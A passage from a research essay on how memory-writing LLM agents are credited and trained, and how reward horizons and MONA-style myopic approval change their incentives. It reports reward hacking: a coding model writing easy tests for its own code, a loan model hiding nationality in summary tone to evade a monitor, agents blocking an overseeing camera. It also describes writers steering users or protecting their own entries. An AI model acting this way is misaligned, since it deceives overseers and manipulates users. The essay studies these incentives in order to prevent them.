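The score without $e_1$ still depends on $e_2$, which the same action wrote, so Step 3 fails even if no later write depends on these entries. The sum is right when every entry adds a fixed amount to the score, but not when entries interact. So storing the door code in two halves earns 0.8 instead of 0.4, and storing the allergy twice earns nothing.

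The writer could even learn to make the bank worse. Suppose that when the code is stored in two halves, the retriever finds both only 75% of the time. The door task then contributes 0.3 to the score instead of 0.4. But deleting either half lowers the score by 0.3, so splitting the code earns 0.3 for each half, or 0.6 in total, which is more than the 0.4 for storing it whole.

Finally, a method can give each write its return-to-go, the sum of the credits from that write onward. This often restores the missing credit for preparation. The rash note's own credit is 0, but its return-to-go includes the penicillin note's 0.6. However, return-to-go also brings back the double credit, this time across several writes. If the writer stores half of the door code now and the other half later, each half gets a credit of 0.4, so the first write's return-to-go is 0.8. A single write storing the whole code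 would have received 0.4.

If the method sums credits across sessions, the writer can learn to store only half of a fact in session 1 and delay storing the rest until session 2. The incentive to do this comes entirely from the summing, not from the later score.

Jia and colleagues use return-to-go within a session, which has less of this risk because their deletion tests cover only single-turn questions and splitting a fact doesn't improve the exam score.

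Credits can be added up without counting the same effect twice. *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) uses rewards for single steps that add up to an agent's effect over a whole episode. In its example, one agent picks up a token worth 10 that another agent would have reached one step later. The first agent gets +10 for the first step and −10 for the second. The total is correctly 0, because the team would have collected the token anyway.

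For a memory bank, the corresponding reward for each write is the change it makes to the later score of the bank so far:

$$r_t = F(B_t) - F(B_{t-1})$$

Adding these up from write $t$ to the end cancels the intermediate scores and leaves $F(B_T) - F(B_{t-1})$, the safe credit from above. The table compares the signals that the first of two writes would receive.

| What the writer does | Increase in the score | Own credit only | Return-to-go of leave-one-out credits | Return-to-go of step changes |
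|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the whole door code now | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Stores half now and half later | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Stores the rash note now and the penicillin note later | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Stores the allergy now and again later | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The last column always matches the actual increase, but computing it requires scoring the bank after each write that changes it. In Jia and colleagues' setup, this would take roughly seven exams per session instead of one.

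The zeros in the last row are sometimes correct. If the writer will store the allergy again whatever the first entry says, the wording of the first entry doesn't affect the score, so there is nothing to learn from that write. The zeros are misleading only if the second write depends on the first.

### Shapley values and retrieval

A Shapley value also subtracts scores from banks that lack the entry, so the subtracted part again cancels if the other entries don't depend on this one. What remains is different, though:

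$$\sum_{S} w(S)\,F(S \cup \{e\})$$

where $S$ is a set of other entries and $w(S)$ is its weight in the Shapley formula. On average, the writer learns to improve the later score over many partial banks, not the score of the bank that will exist.

Replacing a garbled version of the first half of the door code with a readable one raises the full bank's score by 0.4. The entry's Shapley value rises by only 0.2, because in half of the orders the other half of the code has not been added yet. For an allergy entry with a duplicate, the readable version makes no difference to the full bank's score but gets 0.3 more credit, so Shapley credit trains the writer to keep good backups. Both effects still happen in a later session.

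Adding up Shapley values causes fewer problems. If one action wrote the whole bank, the values of its entries add up to the full bank's score minus the empty bank's, and the average update is exactly right. If a first write stores half of the door code, return-to-go gives it the right total of 0.4. The second write raised the score by 0.4 but gets only 0.2, because the other 0.2 went to the first.

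Credit weighted by retrieval gives a write the later score, with nothing subtracted, if the retriever returns the entry, and zero otherwise. Suppose neither of two wordings affects the success rate, which is 0.8, but the retriever returns one for 90% of tasks and the other for 30%. Their average credits are 0.72 and 0.24. Training would push the writer towards the first wording, and the writer might learn to add common words that match many queries.

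Multiplying by an advantage instead of the raw score removes most of this error. Subtracting the average of 0.8 first gives both wordings an average credit of 0. The error from differences in task difficulty remains. Mem-T weights advantages in this way, but the 0.3 that Jia and colleagues give to an entry retrieved for a correct answer depends partly on how often the retriever returns that entry.

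### Tiers, caps and group averages

The exact result in step 4 applies to a plain difference between two scores. Most systems change the credit before training on it.

Jia and colleagues convert the results of each deletion test into a few fixed values. Let $X$ be 1 if the reader answers correctly with the entry and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be the same for the answer without it. For an entry that the reader cited, their values turn out to be equivalent to

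$$u = (X - Y) + 0.6\,XY$$

This is leave-one-out credit plus a bonus of 0.6 whenever the answer is correct both with and without the entry.

For wordings A and B from the start, the effect of the bonus depends on how success with the entry relates to success without it. If the entry never spoils an answer that would have been right without it, the bonus averages 0.24 for both wordings and the gap stays at 0.3. If the answers with and without the entry succeed or fail independently, the credits average 0.59 and 0.22 and the gap grows to 0.37, so the better wording stays ahead in both cases.

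Caps can give entries with different effects the same credit. An entry gets only the highest of its positive credits, so one that the reader needs for five questions earns the same 1.0 as one it needs for a single question. The exam score still differs between them, which is a good reason to keep it in the reward. HiMPO raises negative credits to zero in successful runs, so two wordings with credits of −0.1 and −0.3 would both get 0, and the writer couldn't learn which does less harm.

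Subtracting a group's average has almost no effect on the result. Because the average includes the run's own score, the update from eight independent runs is, on average, seven eighths as large, but it points in the same direction. Chen and colleagues avoid this reduction by comparing each message only with the others. Zhang describes a similar baseline for whole runs, called RLOO. The "leave-one-out" in its name means leaving a run out of an average, not deleting anything from memory.

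GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the runs in a group choose wording A and half choose B, and each run gets the average score for its wording. The scores of 0.8 and 0.5 become advantages of +1 and −1, and so do the credits of 0.4 and 0.1. The deletion test therefore doesn't change the writer's training signal.

The division does change how much each entry counts. A group with scores of 0.51 and 0.50 would also get advantages of +1 and −1, so a choice worth 0.01 would affect training as much as one worth 0.3. Jia and colleagues leave out the division because a standard deviation estimated from only eight runs is unstable and can amplify noise.

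## Which later effects go unpaid, and what would remove the rest

One could describe rewarding a memory writer for later success as training it to plan across sessions. That phrase can mean three different things:

- The writer's reward depends on what happens in later sessions.
- Training makes a write more likely if it has good effects in later sessions.
- The writer has goals for later sessions and chooses its writes to reach them.

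Anyone with the training code can check what the reward depends on. It is less certain whether training favours writes with good later effects. For that to happen, the writer has to produce such writes at least occasionally, and their benefit has to be detectable above the noise. Even if training favours them, the writer may have no goals for later sessions. It may only have learned to record every allergy it comes across, which raises later scores just as well.

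A short-term reward doesn't rule out long-term behaviour either. In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained only to predict the next token can still write coherent paragraphs.

### How long an episode lasts

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The incentivized episode is the period over which training pushes the model to improve outcomes. The intuitive episode is the unit the designers have in mind, such as one conversation. A model can have an incentive to affect the next conversation even if its designers think of each conversation as separate.

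If the training signal for a memory write in session 1 includes the score from session 5, the incentivized episode is at least five sessions long, even though a single session looks like a natural episode because the context window starts empty each time. Measuring that score by deleting one entry doesn't shorten the episode.

Both kinds of episode that Jia and colleagues used to train their writer last one session, including the exam at the end. They also saved versions of the writer during training and kept the one that did best on a development set, which for LoCoMo had 102 questions about nine sessions. This choice can favour a writer whose entries stay useful for several sessions, although no single training update rewarded that. The effect is weak because the choice is limited to versions that training has already produced.

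### Four ways to affect a later session

Leave-one-out credit does leave some later effects unrewarded. To see which, imagine that the nurse's agent talks to live users and can change things outside its memory. In session 1 it does one of four things:

- **A fact.** The writer stores "The patient is allergic to penicillin," and the agent needs this in session 3.
- **A first step.** The writer stores "Next time, ask for access to the pharmacy records." In session 2 the agent asks, the nurse agrees and the writer stores the login. In session 3 the agent uses the login to look up the allergy.
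- **A steering note.** The writer stores "Mention the new parking permits (price: 4 dollars)." The agent mentions the permits in session 2, and in session 3 the nurse asks what they cost. The agent always gets this right with the note and never without it. If nobody had mentioned permits, she would have asked about a drug interaction, and the agent would have had a 50% chance of answering correctly.
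- **An outside change.** The agent sets the clinic door to stay unlocked and stores nothing. In session 3 the door opens without a code.

As before, the allergy task is worth 0.6 and the door task 0.4. The nurse's question is worth 1. The table compares leave-one-out credit on the session 3 tasks with the result of replaying all three sessions without the write or the outside change.

| What the agent does in session 1 | Leave-one-out credit on fixed tasks | Credit from replaying all three sessions |
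|---|---|---|
| Stores a fact | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Stores the first step of a plan | 0 | 0.6 |
| Stores a steering note | 0 or 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Unlocks the door | 0 | 0.4 |

The two methods give the fact the same credit as long as nobody mentions the allergy again. Both add 0.6 for each allergy task in later sessions.

The request for pharmacy access gets no leave-one-out credit for the same reason as the rash note: the login it led to is already in the bank by session 3. Adding up credits across the three sessions would give the request the login's 0.6.

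Within one session, this missing credit may not matter much. In their replay test, Jia and colleagues also estimated how much the training update would change if the measured effects replaced the credit they had assigned. The operations whose training signal reversed changed the update by less than 5% of its total size. But the test replayed fixed dialogues, so no note could lead an agent to ask for something and get it.

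Credit for the steering note depends on where the session 3 question comes from. If the question was written in advance for a benchmark and is about drug interactions, deleting the note changes nothing, so its credit is 0. If the question comes from the live session, it is about parking, and the agent can't answer it without the note, so the credit is 1.0. That is twice the real increase in the score, because the deletion test keeps a question that the nurse would never have asked without the note. Even the 0.5 from the replay may not reflect any benefit to the nurse, who might have been better off asking about the drug interaction.

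Unlocking the door gets no credit because there is no entry to delete. It also reduces the credit of any entry that contains the door code, since the agent no longer needs the code. Replaying the sessions gives the unlocking a credit of 0.4, but only if the researchers first lock the door again.

Crediting single entries narrows the reward most clearly for changes made outside the memory. A model trained only on leave-one-out credit gets no reward for changing the world to make later tasks easier. But most of the trained writers covered here can only edit their memory, so they couldn't make such a change anyway. If the reward also includes a shared score, as in Jia and colleagues' method, an agent with tools would still be rewarded for unlocking the door whenever the scored tasks came afterward.

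### Reward horizons in published systems

The systems differ in how late they measure credit and in whether the credit changes the writer at all.

| Method | When it measures credit | Latest outcome that can change the writer's update | Does the credit train the writer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiMPO | At each rewrite, using the known answer | The result of the current task | Yes |
| Memory-R2 | Right after a session, and again after the last session | Questions put to the bank after up to 32 sessions | Yes |
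| Hindsight Memory-PRM | In an exam at the end of each session | The same exam | Yes |
| BEAM | After each task | None | No |
| MemCredit | After the agent's next action | None | No |

Memory-R2 has the longest horizon, but it rewards only some later effects. It rewards the writer's work in session 1 according to whether facts from that session survive for up to 31 more sessions. This gives the writer an incentive to protect its own entries, for example by adding "never delete this". But the request for pharmacy access would get no credit for the login, because the login first appears in session 2 and questions about it count towards that session.

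HiMPO works within a single task, so its training doesn't reward effects on later sessions, but it does pass some credit back to earlier rewrites in the same task. Yan and colleagues tested whether credit reaches early rewrites that become useful only later. HiMPO scored 0.11 on their measure of recovered credit, while MemPO, which doesn't pass credit back in this way, scored 0.

The main experiments on these three trained writers measure their task performance and the accuracy of their credit, but don't directly test whether a writer plans across sessions. One way to test this would be to tell the writer that the clinic is about to replace its keypad with a card reader. A writer that plans for the next session would skip the door code instead of storing it out of habit. A stronger test would let the writer store an entry that is useful only if the agent follows it up in two later sessions,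 and would compare writers trained with short and long reward horizons.

The nearest evidence comes from moving writers to a new benchmark. Rewriting the storage rules helped the LoCoMo writer that Jia and colleagues tested on LongMemEval. It also raised the accuracy of a writer trained only on exam scores from 44.1% to 52.6%. These gains are more consistent with writers that follow rules and habits than with writers that work out what later sessions will need. But nobody had told either writer what kind of questions to expect, so even a writer that planned ahead could have stored the wrong things.

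### Dropping the reward that flows through one variable

If some later effects shouldn't be rewarded, one option is to remove only those from the reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed a way to do this for what they call delicate parts of the world. These are things, such as a user's preferences, that an agent could easily manipulate and that are hard to write a good reward for.

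To score an action, one first chooses a default action, such as doing nothing. One then works out what value the delicate variable would have had under the default, and scores the real action as if the variable still had that value. If $a$ is the action, $\bar{a}$ is the default and $Z$ is the delicate variable, the agent maximises

$$U(a, Z_{\bar{a}}) \quad \text{instead of} \quad U(a, Z_a)$$

where $U$ is the total reward. The agent can still change $Z$, but it earns nothing by doing so.

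In a simple test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route scores 1 and the short route scores 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent would have to push them into a river to get past. An ordinary agent pushes them. The path-specific agent takes the long route, because its score is calculated as if the person were still on the path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short route, because it responds to changes in the delicate variable (the person's position) but has no incentive to cause them.

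Leave-one-out credit does nearly the opposite. Let $B_a$ be the memory bank that results from action $a$, and let $F(a, B)$ be the later score if the agent works from bank $B$ while the action's other effects stay in place. The total effect of the action then splits into two parts:

$$F(a, B_a) - F(\bar{a}, B_{\bar{a}}) = \underbrace{F(a, B_a) - F(a, B_{\bar{a}})}_{\text{effect through memory}} + \underbrace{F(a, B_{\bar{a}}) - F(\bar{a}, B_{\bar{a}})}_{\text{all other effects}}$$

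Leave-one-out credit rewards only the effects that pass through memory, while a path-specific objective that treated memory as the delicate variable would reward only the other effects. Suppose the agent stores a note about the allergy and also unlocks the door, for a total effect of 1.0. Leave-one-out credit gives 0.6, for the note, and the path-specific objective gives 0.4, for the door.

The match is inexact, because leave-one-out credit misses effects that pass through later entries, such as the login.

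Treating the whole memory bank as delicate would remove the incentive to write useful entries along with the incentive to write harmful ones. Treating what users do as delicate makes more sense. The steering note would then be scored on the question the nurse would have asked without it. The agent has a 50% chance of answering that question correctly with or without the note, so the note gets no credit. The allergy note keeps its 0.6. In benchmarks with fixed dialogues and questions, such as LoCoMo, memory entries already can't change what users do.

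With live users, someone has to estimate what the nurse would have asked. Experiments alone generally can't show this once effects extend over more than one step, because the same nurse can't both hear about the permits and not hear about them. A simulated nurse could provide an estimate, but only one as good as the simulation.

Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee that the delicate variable is safe. Farquhar and colleagues simulated users who become more interested in whatever topics a recommendation system shows them. Their method slowed the drift in users' tastes but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, an agent that answers parking questions well may get more of them, whether or not anyone rewards it for that.

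### Selecting notes without training the writer

The recommendation experiment is also relevant to systems such as BEAM and MemCredit, which select entries but don't train the writer. In the simulation, each recommender learned from clicks by gradient descent. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful ones. This favoured recommenders that had made their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues reduced the effect by changing the score used for selection.

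Selecting memory entries by credit could have a similar result. Suppose an untrained writer produces a varied set of notes, and a few happen to have far-reaching effects. If the selector gives those notes high values, the agent reads them more often and they affect more sessions. The writer may also read them while writing new entries and imitate their style. The bank then fills with notes of this kind, even though nobody has changed the writer's weights.

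How late the selector measures credit determines which notes spread. MemQ would give the request for pharmacy access some credit for a success two sessions later, because it passes value back to earlier entries, but BEAM and MemCredit would give it none. The steering note could get high credit even under BEAM, because the agent needs it to answer the question about parking.

Selection turns into training if someone later trains a writer on the entries that did best, as *Mem-T* does.

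### MONA: replacing later outcomes with a forecast

MONA removes the reward for later outcomes altogether, whichever route the effect takes. It rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be:

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_i, a_i) = r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation, $a_i$ is the action, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the forecast, which Farquhar and colleagues call approval. The overseer can think as far ahead as they like, but must make the forecast before seeing what the action leads to. The researchers prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to make the current action look good to the overseer.

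The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each, the two methods use the same rewards for each step and differ only in whether later rewards can influence the training of earlier steps.

In the coding task, ordinary training led the model to write easy tests for its own code. MONA's measured score was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

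The loan task is the closest to agent memory. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. That text works like a memory entry because it is all that reaches the next step. By design, nationality always predicted the correct decision in the data, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

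A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh applicant whose income barely covered their expenses, the summary described the finances favourably. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, the summary stressed how little money was left. The model trained with MONA didn't learn to do this, and got about the highest score possible without using nationality.

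The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still hid nationality in the summary instead of mentioning it openly. A memory writer might therefore learn to pass on hidden information even without a penalty for stating it openly.

In the third setting, a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera sees this happen. Agents trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera and push in two boxes, but agents trained with a horizon of one step did not.

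### Why an immediate exam isn't enough

Another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments suggests that measuring credit soon after a write does not give the same protection. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's forecast with an actual result. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the decision, and the summary's approval depended on how good that decision was. The model being trained received this reward immediately, yet it again learned to encode nationality, this time in a way the frozen copy detected.

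Many memory systems also reward the writer for a frozen reader's success. Hindsight Memory-PRM does this in its exams, and Memory-R2 does it right after each session. Their short horizons limit how many sessions the writer has an incentive to affect. But the writer can still learn to write anything that raises the reader's score, whether or not a human would understand why it works. Subtracting the score the reader gets without the entry doesn't remove this incentive.

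Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, starting from the agent's action. The researchers expect it will often be better to predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, which gives the agent more freedom. Simulating the rest of the task is less safe, and waiting for the real result is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

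They left it to others to test how this choice affects safety and performance. Heath (2026) began this testing in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the original experiment's released data, the agent hacked its reward in 91.5% of episodes with ordinary training and in none with MONA, where it behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the exact forecasts with learned ones. One simple classifier predicted how likely a step was to belong to intended behaviour, another predicted how likely it was to belong to hacking, and the difference between the predictions became the approval.

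The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. The lack of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might have produced a more capable agent or brought the hacking back.

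### MONA for a memory write

None of these experiments trains a writer that keeps memory across sessions, but the method could be applied to one fairly directly. The immediate reward could depend on whether an entry is accurate and well formed, much like the content check in Mem-α. An overseer would then read the conversation and the entry and estimate how useful the entry will be. Later sessions would not affect the reward.

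The overseer would probably give the allergy note a high score and the steering note a low one. It would reward the request for pharmacy access only after deciding that the agent should have that access. If the same rule covered the agent's other actions, unlocking the door would get a low score even if it made every later session easier. To be rewarded, a note that the user never checks the test results would need a purpose the overseer accepted.

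Jia and colleagues' critic also makes forecasts, but it learned to make them from later outcomes, so it could give high scores to entries that work for reasons nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues raise the same concern about using a prediction market as the overseer in the loan task. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, which would encourage the model to hide it.

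Jia and colleagues also don't use the critic's scores myopically. For about the last two thirds of training, each write receives the lowest critic score given to it or any later write in the session. To follow MONA, training would have to use each write's own critic score and drop the return-to-go and the exam score.

This would probably make the writer less effective. In Jia and colleagues' data, a manual score for an entry's importance had a correlation of −0.07 with the measured effect of deleting it. The critic's scores had a rank correlation of 0.639 with labels based on later use. These figures aren't directly comparable because their targets differ, but they suggest that an entry's value is hard to judge without learning from outcomes. The method can still work with inaccurate forecasts. In Camera Dropbox, agents with very noisy forecasts could do the task without hacking if the researchers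 chose a suitable horizon, which was longer than one step.

The choice of step matters for memory too. If a step is a single write, the overseer must judge many small decisions in every session. If a step is a whole session, the overseer has less to score, but the writer can spread a harmful plan over several entries that each look innocent on their own. MONA also can't prevent a writer from making a single useless entry sound important.

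Finally, the writer would lose strategies that work but that the overseer doesn't expect to work. For example, Jia and colleagues' writer learned to build merged entries, but an overseer who didn't know how the retriever works might have preferred separate, tidier notes. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They proposed it for more capable systems, whose strategies people may no longer be able to evaluate.
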